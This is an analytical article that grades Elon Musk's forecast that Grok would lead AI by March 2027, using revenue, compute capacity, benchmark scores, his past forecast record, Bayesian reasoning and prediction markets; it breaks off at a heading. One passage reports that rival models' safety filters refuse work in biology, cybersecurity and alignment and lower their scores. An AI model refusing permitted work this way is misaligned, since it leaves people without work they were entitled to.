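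This was also an easier forecast than most of Musk's. When he made it, seven weeks before the end of September, he could see July's revenue and the contracts customers had signed. By the time the results came out, analysts expected much the same thing. Gerut cites forecasts of $6.47 billion for AI and $6.38 billion for the other two businesses.

### Who pays for it

SpaceX told analysts in August that new agreements to rent out computing capacity brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, more than 60% of its AI revenue. For the third quarter, the company named rentals, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok as the main reasons for growth, but it didn't say how much each contributed.

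According to the filing for SpaceX's stock-market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Three months at the full price come to $3.75 billion, which is roughly half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter and about a quarter of the whole company's revenue. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 GPUs, after a period at a lower price. eWEEK reported that the AI start-up Reflection AI is also a customer.

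Apart from Anthropic's payments and advertising, about $3.3 billion of the third quarter's AI revenue came from Google, Reflection AI, any other rental customers, Cursor's first seven weeks, X subscriptions, and Grok. Grok's share was probably much smaller. In the second quarter, the segment brought in about $960 million, excluding the new rental agreements. If about $500 million of that was from advertising, as in the third quarter, Grok and X subscriptions together brought in about $450 million. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that use of Grok's models, measured in tokens, tripled after Grok 4.5 came out in July. Even if revenue from Grok and X subscriptions had also tripled, it would have been less than a fifth of the third quarter's AI revenue.

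The revenue forecast came true largely because other labs needed computers, so the revenue is poor evidence that Grok is catching up. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the last company to rent the servers that train Grok. That goes a little far, since a lab that is short of chips will rent from almost anyone.

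### What SpaceX has built

Companies usually measure the capacity of AI data centres by the electric power their equipment is rated to use. The table below gives Musk's main capacity forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | First Memphis cluster running by autumn 2025 | Met on time, about a year early |
| January 2026 | Colossus II at 1.5 gigawatts in April | Met late at best |
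| 4 August 2026 | Over 2 gigawatts in all by the end of 2026 | Still open |
| 20 October 2026 | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 | Still open |
| 4 August 2026 | Closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027 | Still open |
| 20 October 2026 | About 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 | Still open |

Of Musk's forecasts, the one for the first Memphis cluster had the best result. He had told investors to expect the cluster in the autumn of 2025. xAI says it built the cluster in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92. By that autumn, xAI had already trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on it and released both.

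Musk's forecast for Colossus II was less accurate. He announced in January 2026 that it was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. But SpaceX reported company-wide capacity, including the original Colossus, of 1 gigawatt in the first quarter and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. Colossus II therefore can't have reached 1.5 gigawatts by the end of June, and the claim that it had a gigawatt in January looks overstated too. SpaceX nevertheless wrote in its listing documents that it was the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster.

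SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year, which is very fast. To pass 2 gigawatts by December, it has to add only about 0.1 gigawatts a month after June, less than it added per month in the second quarter. The October target requires more, 0.18 to 0.27 gigawatts a month. According to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call, Musk expected to add about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in each remaining month of the year. A GB300 needs very roughly 2 kilowatts with its cooling, so these chips would add about 0.4 gigawatts a month. If they arrive and work as planned, SpaceX should meet both targets for 2026.

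The forecast for 2027 is much bolder. Musk said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of that year, which means adding about 0.8 gigawatts a month, six times the pace of the second quarter. He also said the company would keep adding chips at the same rate. That would be 2.4 million chips in a year, and each would have to use about 4 kilowatts to add the 10 gigawatts needed. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses more power than the GB300, but SpaceX will probably also have to install chips faster than it did in late 2026.

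Musk allows for delays when he forecasts construction, but rarely when he makes forecasts about Grok. In August he said SpaceX was aiming for 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but that he expected about 15 because perhaps a quarter of the projects would take longer than planned.

SpaceX can also spend more to meet a construction target it might otherwise miss. In August its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts that capital spending in each of the next two quarters would be close to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. Third-quarter spending was $19.6 billion, but by October the company expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, 金融界 reported. That is about twice what Johnsen had suggested, and it helps explain why the capacity targets went up. More spending can speed up Grok's development too, but it can't prevent Anthropic from releasing a better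 model.

### A $100 billion run rate

In August SpaceX forecast that its annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, would reach $100 billion in December 2026. To meet that forecast, the company has to take in about $8.3 billion that month. The forecast covers rockets, Starlink and Cursor as well as AI, although Johnsen said rentals would contribute most of the growth.

Revenue averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter and was about $5.6 billion in September on the straight-line estimate. Google's full fee adds up to $0.9 billion a month from October. SpaceX had signed other rental contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months from October, an average of $1.1 billion a month. That leaves a gap of about $0.7 billion a month, which growth at Starlink, Cursor and Grok or later rental deals would have to fill. Closing the gap looks achievable, but Musk was exaggerating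 when he said SpaceX would get there if it "basically did nothing".

SpaceX said in October that it was still on track to meet the forecast, which remains open. The quarterly accounts won't show December separately, so investors will have to rely on the company for the figure. Because the annual rate is December's revenue multiplied by 12, an extra $100 million from a few rocket launches that month would add $1.2 billion to the rate, even though the launches might not recur in January.

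Musk's forecast for the following December is five times as large. On 20 October he told investors that the run rate could be between $500 billion and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. On 6 November he told the investor Ron Baron that it would probably exceed $500 billion, but he put the chance of $1 trillion at about 2% (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk says SpaceX annual recurring revenue likely to top US$500 billion*).

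These numbers come from Musk's guess, on the August call, that Rubin chips could earn $30 to $50 a year per watt of capacity. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would earn $300 billion to $500 billion a year, the same range he gave employees a week later (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). SpaceX was earning less than that in the third quarter, when its AI revenue without advertising was $7 billion, or $28 billion a year, on at least 1.4 gigawatts, which is no more than $20 a watt. The Google contract is more encouraging for Musk, at about $100,000 a year for each GPU, or around $50 a watt if each needs 2 kilowatts. But prices that high reflect a shortage, and they may not last if SpaceX and its competitors all build as much as they plan to.

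### From compute to first place

In his September forecast, Musk assumed that skill at building data centres would help put Grok in front. SpaceX made a similar case in its listing documents, writing that compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" for complex reasoning and agentic work. Grok's history gives this some support, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took a first place after a big increase in compute.

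How much SpaceX's construction helps Grok also depends on what limits the industry. In August Musk said the main constraint was memory chips, because supply was growing by 20% a year and demand by 200%. In October he said it was power, cooling and infrastructure more than the chips themselves. SpaceX's engineers have a real advantage if he was right in October, but if memory chips are the main constraint, the number of chips Nvidia will sell to SpaceX matters more. Other companies can bid for those chips too.

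The argument is weaker if you count only the compute that trains Grok. Musk expected training's share of capacity to fall over time to perhaps 10%, with the rest going to customers and to running Grok for its users. Ten percent of 13 gigawatts is 1.3 gigawatts, slightly less than SpaceX's entire capacity in June 2026. If the share were already 10% at the end of 2026, Grok would have at most 0.3 gigawatts for training, less than the 0.4 gigawatts the whole company had when Grok 4 took first place in 2025. The real share in 2026 may well be higher, and newer chips do more computation per watt. But a rival with 1 gigawatt could train on more compute than SpaceX with 3 if it used half its capacity for training.

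Morningstar says the Anthropic deal makes money from "dormant capacity". If those chips were idle in the spring of 2026, that is further evidence that a compute shortage didn't delay Grok 5. Musk plans a much larger training cluster for 2027, but more chips won't help much if the problem is the software or the research.

The rentals add less to Anthropic's and Google's computing capacity than the total they rent, because the two labs could have found some of it elsewhere and many of the chips would have ended up in someone's data centre anyway. SpaceX mainly helps them by getting the chips running sooner. But the lead in AI has changed hands within weeks, so a few months of extra compute is valuable to a competitor.

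The best argument for renting GPUs to Anthropic is that the income pays for more computing capacity, though it will come too late to do much for Grok by March 2027, when Musk's forecast runs out. Johnsen said new spending on compute was earning back its cost in less than a year, so a GPU rented out now could pay for another one for Grok next year.

SpaceX could take the capacity back sooner, because either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX had given notice on the day of Musk's forecast, it would have had those chips for Grok by 23 December, three months before the deadline. It would also have lost $15 billion a year of the $100 billion run rate that Musk had told investors was not in doubt.

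## The September forecast as of early December 2026

SpaceX's data centres have kept growing since Musk made his forecast, but the Grok models available to the public have not improved. As of 5 December 2026, ten weeks after his posts, the company's newest full release is still Grok 4.7, which came out three days before the posts. Grok 4.8 is in beta testing.

The gaps between releases have been getting longer. Grok 4.6 came out 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came out 40 days after that. By 5 December, SpaceXAI had gone 75 days without another release. Musk's timetable depends on accelerating progress, so the longer gaps are a bad sign, but not a conclusive one, because a lab can make rapid progress that outsiders don't see until the next release.

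SpaceXAI has apparently done better with Grok Bot, an assistant that Musk wants businesses to use like a virtual employee. On the October earnings call, according to 金融界, he said he had never seen a product grow so fast and that people were using it more each week. He expected to offer it widely to businesses within weeks, and thought it might eventually use most of the company's AI computing capacity. That demand would help revenue, but it wouldn't show that Grok Bot runs on the best model.

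### How far the rivals have moved

On the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, Grok 4.6 is 27 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and five points behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Grok 4.7 is better than Grok 4.6, but if Artificial Analysis had tested it by then, it can't have scored more than 50, the score of the sixth-placed model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

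The index combines nine tests, and no model came first on more than three of them. SpaceXAI did not lead any of the tests, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each led at least one.

Grok's price advantage has also gone, at least for Grok 4.6 on these tests. Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task, while Grok 4.6 scores 31 and costs $4.68, nearly five times as much.

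Some of the gap comes from the choice of tests. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or will be able to) was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one. Artificial Analysis wrote in September that it had delayed changes during the preceding months' big launches to keep the index stable. So Grok 4.6 got its flattering August score on tests that were already due for replacement.

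Anthropic and OpenAI are also well ahead on a newer benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. When the research firm SemiAnalysis launched it on 1 November, the top model, Opus 5.5, scored only 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported the 26 November leaderboard in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Neon, were fifth and sixth with 10.9% and 10.1%, so any Grok model on the list must have scored 10.1% or less. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues also described notable releases that month from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot, but none from SpaceXAI.

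### The first deadline

To meet the first half of the forecast, Grok has to match either Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.1 looks like the easier model to beat. Grok 4.7 already outscored it on three of the seven tests in SpaceXAI's launch table, and another gain as large as the one from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 would put Grok ahead on nearly all of them. The last column below adds that gain to Grok 4.7's score on each test.

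| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Grok 4.7 | Grok after another equal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 51.8% | 46.3% | 52.2% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 70.0% | 71.0% | 76.8% |
| EEBench | 56.4% | 64.0% | 75.0% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 (rating) | 1,678 | 1,657 | 1,768 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 38.0% | 55.7% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.7% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | 62.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

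This projection is crude, because gains often shrink as scores rise and SpaceXAI chose the tests. But it suggests that a good, ordinary release in November or December could have been enough to meet Musk's forecast, at least on the company's own figures. GPT-6 Astra is a harder target, because Grok 4.7 is probably at least seven points behind it on the October index.

Musk doesn't seem to have expected Grok 4.8 to reach that level. In mid-September, IT之家 reported that he had said Grok 4.9 might be in the same class as Astra and Fable. If that is still the plan, SpaceXAI has to finish testing Grok 4.8 and release Grok 4.9 by Christmas Eve.

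The early end of Musk's window, 24 November, passed without a release. The verdict remains *still open* until 24 December. If outside testers found before then that the Grok 4.8 beta was level with Fable 5.1, calling the forecast missed would be somewhat unfair, since Musk wrote only that SpaceX would have such a model.

A Grok that met this target would still trail the best models of early December. No model scored above 12% on GDPx when the benchmark launched, so a model that only matched September's best would probably score 12% or less today. That is roughly Google's level, and well below GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. The user who told Musk that OpenAI and Anthropic would have something better by then was right.

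### What Musk told investors in October

Musk linked the September forecast to his company's hardware. Within about a day of the forecast, he posted details of the company's computing clusters, and IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026) reported them together with the six-month target. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) put the planned total at about 1.44 million GPUs.

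Musk was more careful on the earnings call of 20 October. According to 金融界, he said SpaceX planned to complete the world's most powerful training cluster by the end of the second quarter, with 440,000 units of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. He thought this would greatly help Grok become possibly the best model, or at least a very competitive one. This wording comes from a Chinese translation, so "possibly" may not convey exactly how confident he was, but the fallback to "very competitive" is clear. He hadn't offered that alternative in September, when he had only attached a condition to first place.

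"The end of the second quarter", as used on the October 2026 call, must mean the end of June 2027, which is 14 weeks after Musk's deadline for taking the lead in AI. Part of the cluster may be running by March, but training a model also takes time. xAI launched Grok 3 nearly seven months after switching on its first Memphis cluster. The same interval from the end of June 2027 would put the launch of a model trained on the new cluster in late January 2028.

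If each unit is one GPU and uses 3 to 4 kilowatts with cooling, the cluster would need 1.3 to 1.8 gigawatts of power, about as much as all of SpaceX's AI data centres had in June 2026.

The two statements are compatible, since Grok could take the lead in March on the hardware SpaceX already has and keep it with the new cluster. But if Musk had been confident of that, it would be odd to tell investors that a cluster due in June might make Grok the best. He gave no odds for Grok, though on the same call he put the chance of recovering both stages of the next Starship flight at more than 50% and called passing 20 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027 unlikely but no longer impossible.

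### The pace SpaceXAI would need

Suppose Grok is *G* months behind the leaders, and SpaceXAI improves *k* times as fast as they do. After *t* months, the gap is *G* − (*k* − 1)*t* months. The gap stays the same if *k* is 1 and shrinks by one month every month if *k* is 2.

Musk's two dates determine how fast Grok must improve in the second half of the forecast. If Grok reaches the leaders' September level after two and a half months, it will still be two and a half months behind, because the leaders will have kept improving. To catch up in the remaining three and a half months, Grok must improve *k* times as fast as they do, where *k* is 1 + 2.5/3.5, or about 1.7.

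The value of *k* depends heavily on when Grok reaches September's level. If Grok had done so after two months, it would have had four months to close a two-month gap, and *k* would have been 1.5, but it missed that date. If it gets there on 24 December, the last day of the window, it will have three months to close a three-month gap, and *k* will have to be 2.

How fast Grok needed to improve before the first date depends on how far behind it was in September, which nobody knows precisely. The table assumes that Grok reaches the leading models' September level after two and a half months.

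| Gap on 24 September | *k* needed up to the first date | *k* needed from then to late March |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3.5 months | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4.3 months | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Musk's "second derivative" is a claim that *k* will rise. In the table, *k* rises only if the starting gap was less than 4.3 months. With a gap of six months, SpaceXAI would have to improve quickly to reach the first date and could then slow down, which is the opposite of what Musk described. So his timetable makes sense only if he thought Grok was at most about four months behind. That was a defensible view in September, when Grok 4.7 was beating Fable 5.1 on some tests.

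If *k* rises steadily from 1 to 2 over the six months, a three-month gap closes just in time, but three-quarters of it remains halfway through. A company relying on acceleration can therefore be on schedule in December despite having closed little of the gap. This counts in Musk's favour, but it also makes the forecast hard to check before it is due.

SpaceXAI has managed this sort of pace before. Its lag fell from about seven months in March to perhaps six to ten weeks in August, a *k* of about 2 for five months. But the August figure understated the lag, for the reasons above, and catching up is probably easier than overtaking, because a lab that is behind can copy what has worked for others and knows its target is possible.

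Grok's progress also seems to have been slowing by August. Only 5 of the 23 points it had gained since Grok 4.3 came after Grok 4.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). It gained about 1.8 points a week before the launch of Grok 4.5 and 1 point a week after it, so on this index the second derivative was negative just before Musk began relying on it. But points get harder to earn near the top of a scale, and Grok 4.5 had the advantage of a new base model, so these figures don't establish a trend.

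SpaceXAI could accelerate its progress in at least one way, by using each model to write better training examples for the next. According to the company's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), it used Grok 4.5 to rewrite many of the worked examples on which it trained Grok 4.6, then filtered out the bad ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI can do the same, and they have stronger models to start from.

New hardware may not raise *k* either. If the chips SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google help them as much as its other new chips help Grok, *k* stays the same.

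Judged by public models alone, SpaceXAI's position has worsened since September. If Grok was three months behind on the day of the forecast, then with no new release it was about 5.4 months behind on 5 December. It had 3.6 months left, so *k* would have to average 2.5 from then on. This somewhat understates SpaceXAI's progress, because Grok 4.8 exists but has not been released. If it or Grok 4.9 comes out on 24 December and matches September's best model, the required *k* will return to 2.

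Checking the forecast in March will require a scale that doesn't shift when the tests change. In October Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index that tracks models over time on one continuous scale, and it may be the best measure to use.

### What Grok 5 could change

The most straightforward way for the forecast to come true is for Grok 5 to be very good. Musk's latest estimate is that it will be released by about 10 February, six weeks before the deadline. He said it should beat Opus 5.5, but by late November that was no longer enough to lead. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on GDPx was more than 50% higher than Opus 5.5's had been when it topped the list at the start of the month. Grok 5 would have to beat Opus 5.5 by a wide margin, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both been releasing strong models at least every couple of months.

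Google's progress in autumn 2026 shows that a lab can recover quickly. SemiAnalysis had predicted the demise of Gemini earlier in the year, and Kan and colleagues admitted in November that this was clearly wrong. Even well-informed outsiders can therefore be too pessimistic about a company that has fallen behind. But even after this recovery, Kan and colleagues judged Google to be decisively behind Anthropic and OpenAI in nearly all the fields they tested.

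The timing of a lead could also matter. Grok 3 led the arena for five weeks. A lead of that length starting on 10 February would end on 17 March, a week before the deadline, but excluding it for that reason would seem too strict.

### Leading in public

SpaceXAI could also appear to lead without having the most capable model, most easily by choosing a favorable measure. When it launched Grok 4.6, it published a chart of the Artificial Analysis index that put the model one point behind Fable 5 but left out Opus 5, which ranked first. Eight days later, 24/7 Wall St. reported, Musk shared a post about Grok's tie for first place on the narrower Agentic Index. Five companies each led at least one of the nine tests in October, so SpaceXAI should be able to find a measure on which it leads in March.

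A model can also be popular without being the most capable. In November some X users called Gemini 4 Neon the best model in the world when it ranked sixth on GDPx. Kan and colleagues thought such opinions reflected how pleasant a model is to work with more than how intelligent it is, and they found OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant. An agreeable Grok could likewise do well in the arena without closing the gap in capability.

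Rivals may not release their best models, which is the bigger complication. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

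Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety filters that block some work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI do what people intend), which lowers their overall scores on GDPx. Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to more refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models. A Grok with looser filters could come first in those fields without being more capable than its competitors.

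Musk's task would be much easier if rivals stopped releasing models. The gap is again taken to be 5.4 months. If the leaders' public models stopped improving in early December, SpaceXAI would have to make 5.4 months' worth of progress in 3.6 months, which needs a *k* of 1.5 instead of 2.5.

If Grok took first place because Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, the forecast would be right about released models but probably wrong about capability. Both companies could keep using their private models for their own research, so their actual lead might grow. Neither had stopped by the end of November, when both had just released new flagship models. SpaceXAI would also still have to get past Google, which overtook it this autumn.

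## Scoring the forecasts and estimating the odds

By 5 December 2026, nineteen of the forecasts Musk had made about his AI business since March 2024 could be judged. Four had come true on time, none of them about overtaking a rival.

These counts use a strict reading, in which every word of a forecast must hold true and "soon" means within a year. Under a generous reading, Musk's words have the most favourable meaning they can reasonably have, and late delivery earns credit. For example, Grok 4 counts as a late replacement for Grok 3.5, which xAI skipped.

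The table includes only public forecasts about rank, release or output that have a stated or implied deadline and an outcome outsiders can check. The dismissal of Anthropic has no date, but it qualifies because "never" covers every date. Where Musk raised a target, both versions share a row.

| Date | Forecast | Type | Deadline | Strict verdict | Generous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2024 | Grok 2 to exceed current AI on all metrics | Rank | May 2024, the planned release | Missed | Met late |
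| Jul 2024 | World's most powerful AI by every metric | Rank | Dec 2024 | Missed | Met late |
| Aug 2025 | Far beyond every company but Google | Rank | "Soon" | Missed | Missed |
| Aug 2025 | Then significantly ahead of Google | Rank | "Soon", then later | Missed | Partly met |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic cannot win | Rank | None | Missed | Missed |
| Nov 2025 | Grok 5 to be the smartest AI by a significant margin | Rank | Mar 2026 | Missed | Still open |
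| Mar 2026 | xAI to catch up | Rank | Dec 2026 | Still open | Partly met |
| Mar 2026 | xAI to be far ahead | Rank | 2029 | Still open | Still open |
| Aug 2026 | Grok 4.7 to exceed all current models | Rank | 1 Sep 2026, the planned release | Missed | Missed |
| Sep 2026 | Match Fable and GPT-6 | Rank | 24 Dec 2026 | Still open | Still open |
| Sep 2026 | Lead the field | Rank | About 24 Mar 2027 | Still open | Still open |
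| Nov 2026 | Grok 5 to beat Opus 5.5 | Rank | About 10 Feb 2027 | Still open | Still open |
| Spring 2024 | Grok 2 out | Release | May 2024 | Met late | Met late |
| Jul 2024 | Grok 3 out | Release | Dec 2024 | Met late | Met late |
| Feb 2025 | Grok 3 out within weeks | Release | Mar 2025 | Met on time | Met on time |
| Spring 2025 | Grok 3.5 out | Release | Before Grok 4 | Missed | Met late |
| Autumn 2025 | Grok 5 out | Release | Dec 2025 | Missed | Missed |
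| Nov 2025 | Grok 5 out | Release | Mar 2026 | Missed | Missed |
| Jun 2026 | A model trained from scratch every month | Release | Monthly to Dec 2026 | Missed | Missed |
| Aug 2026 | Grok 4.6 out next week | Release | Mid-Aug 2026 | Met on time | Met on time |
| Aug 2026 | Grok 4.7 out in three or four weeks | Release | 1 Sep 2026 | Met late | Met late |
| Aug 2026 | Grok 5 out | Release | Dec 2026 | Still open | Still open |
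| Spring 2024 | First Memphis cluster running | Output | Autumn 2025 | Met on time | Met on time |
| Jan 2026 | Colossus II at 1.5 gigawatts | Output | Apr 2026 | Missed | Met late |
| Aug 2026 | AI to earn more than the rest of SpaceX | Output | Sep 2026 | Met on time | Met on time |
| Aug 2026 | AI to earn significantly more than the rest | Output | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Still open | Still open |
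| Aug 2026 | Over 2 gigawatts, later 2.5 to 3 | Output | Dec 2026 | Still open | Still open |
| Aug 2026 | Closer to 10 gigawatts than 5, later about 13 | Output | Dec 2027 | Still open | Still open |
| Aug 2026 | Revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Output | Dec 2026 | Still open | Still open |
| Oct 2026 | Revenue at a rate of $500 billion to $1 trillion a year | Output | Dec 2027 | Still open | Still open |

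The list is surely incomplete, because Musk posts constantly, and the gaps probably aren't random. People keep quoting failed boasts for years but forget modest forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), for example, covers by its own description the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five of its 12 predictions and counted one as a hit, with a Musk forecast among the misses. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so you'd expect a low score even if the same people's other forecasts were sensible.

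The rule also excludes at least one forecast that Musk got roughly right. In August 2025 he said Google had the "highest probability" of being the leader, a claim that no single outcome can prove or refute. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, Google then won every monthly contest for best model until January 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*.

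### How the three types compare

| Type | Settled (strict) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Release | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Musk did best on output, where rivals can interfere least, and worst on rank. But the sample is small. Only two of the ten settled rank and output forecasts came true on time, and both were about output. If the type of forecast made no difference, chance would still produce that result about 7% of the time (3 in 45).

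Some of these forecasts also covered shorter periods. Musk forecast the two models that came out on time only days before their release, and he made the revenue forecast seven weeks before its deadline. But he forecast the Memphis cluster more than a year ahead, and it arrived early. No release he forecast more than two weeks ahead came out on time, and the first half of his September forecast allowed SpaceX up to three months.

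### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to turn a short record into a probability. His method assumes at the start that a forecaster's true success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After *s* successes in *n* tries, each possible rate *p* gets a weight proportional to *p*^*s*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). The estimated chance that the next try succeeds is the weighted average of these rates, which is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a record with no successes still gives an estimate above zero.

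The answer depends on which rank forecasts count.

| Forecasts counted | Successes | Tries | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settled rank forecasts, strict reading | 0 | 7 | 11% |
| Only those about Musk's company or model beating the field | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| The same five, with Grok 2 as a success | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| Settled on the generous reading, late successes allowed | 2 | 7 | 33% |

The five forecasts in the second row are probably the most similar to September's. That row leaves out the dismissal of Anthropic and counts the August 2025 post as one forecast instead of two. The third row is defensible because Musk's post about Grok 2 gave no date, and Grok 2 did beat the models available when he wrote it. The last row measures something different, because a forecast that comes true late has still failed if the date was what mattered. No forecast about rank came true on time on either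 reading.

The 14% figure is a fair starting point, but it is uncertain. With no successes in five tries, the same calculation gives a 90% range of about 1% to 39% for the true rate. The imaginary success and failure also affect the result a lot when there are only five real cases. Adding them assumes that Musk began with an even chance of being right, which is generous for a claim to finish first among about five serious labs. If you start from one in five instead, and give that assumption the same weight, the estimate falls to 6%.

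Other problems push the figure up. The five forecasts overlap, since the delay to Grok 5 caused one to fail and contributed to the failure of another. If they are only as informative as three independent forecasts, the estimate rises to 20%. If the list of seven is missing two rank forecasts that came true on time, the estimate based on that list would rise from 11% to 27%. Several verdicts also depend on what "current" or "significantly" meant, so another careful scorer could easily get a different count.

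### What the announcement adds

Those rates come from occasions when Musk had made a forecast, so his making another is no reason to raise them. Starting from odds that ignore the announcement makes it easier to see what it adds. Grok 3 was first or joint first in the arena for 35 days, and Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index for 29. Those 64 days are about 9% of the time between the start of 2025 and 5 December 2026, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 10. This slightly favors Musk, because it uses whichever measure suited Grok each time.

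Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that Musk would forecast a lead if one were coming, divided by the chance that he would forecast it if one weren't. If those chances are 95% and 80%, the ratio is about 1.2, and the probability of a lead rises from 9% to 11%. For an executive who would make the forecast 80% of the time when a lead was coming and 20% of the time when one wasn't, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would rise to 29%.

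Musk looks much more like the first kind of forecaster. He promised a lead in July 2024, seven months before one came, and again in August and November 2025, but no lead followed those two forecasts. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, found the same habit in Musk's forecasts about AI in general. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, said that Musk had in essence just pushed back the date. The two claims aren't quite the same, but both put some sort of superhuman AI less than two years away.

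He had other reasons to sound confident in September. He was answering a heckler, he runs a listed company, and Forbes Italia noted that the forecast came on the eve of important AI talks in Washington, which he attended.

The ratio isn't exactly 1, because Musk doesn't always predict victory. He conceded the lead to Anthropic in July 2026, and in November he said Grok 4.8 wouldn't beat Opus 5.5. Such admissions are more informative than his boasts because he makes them less often. Ehsan reported in November that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI. If he would say that 40% of the time when SpaceX was about to take the lead and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the 9% estimate drops to about 6%. But bosses also say such things to make people work harder, so even that drop may be too large.

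Evidence about the models can move the odds much further. If Grok 5 comes out in February and an outside index ranks it first, the probability that SpaceX will lead in late March would rise from 9% to 58%, assuming a 70% chance of that happening if SpaceX is going to lead and a 5% chance if it isn't. If February ends without Grok 5, the probability would fall from 9% to 3%, assuming a 20% chance of that happening if SpaceX is going to lead and a 60% chance if it isn't. These inputs are guesses, but under any reasonable guesses a post on X would change the probability less.

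### Market prices

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents implies a probability of about 3%. Polymarket and Kalshi both run contracts on the best AI model, and the ones closest to Musk's deadline are for the end of 2026.

Traders have become less confident in Grok over the year. Around 24 January, prices listed by Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, implied a 24% chance that it would be the best AI at the end of 2026. In March, PredictMarketCap reported 11% on Kalshi, with Anthropic's Claude at 48%. On 29 July, three weeks after Grok 4.5 came out, xAI was at 3% on Polymarket, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*.

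The last price may be unreliable, because people had traded only about $30,000 on that contract in its lifetime and one trader could have moved it. The price also predates Grok 4.6 and Musk's September posts. Google stood at 12% in the same market, and by 24 November its models held the top three places on the leaderboard that decides the bet.

That leaderboard is LMArena's, now called Arena, with its adjustment for answer style switched off. The bets therefore depend on which answers visitors prefer, a narrower question than who leads in AI. From August 2025 to October 2026, Google won seven of Polymarket's monthly contests and Anthropic won eight. xAI won none, but neither did OpenAI, which led the Artificial Analysis index for part of that time. After no wins in 15 months, the rule of succession gives xAI a 6% chance of winning the next month, though the months are far from independent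 because one strong model can win several in a row.

Traders have also overestimated Grok's chances. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that for two weeks in March 2025, around Grok 3's release, traders gave Grok a 35% chance of being the best model at the end of that year, ahead of both ChatGPT and Gemini. Google won that market. In January 2026, prices on Solflare implied a 65% chance that xAI would have a top-ranked model at some point in the year. Grok might have led briefly between the monthly checks, but it hadn't ranked first in any of them by the end of October. If a strong Grok 5 comes out in February, its price will probably jump, and traders could again overestimate its chances.

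### Todd's scoring of other forecasters

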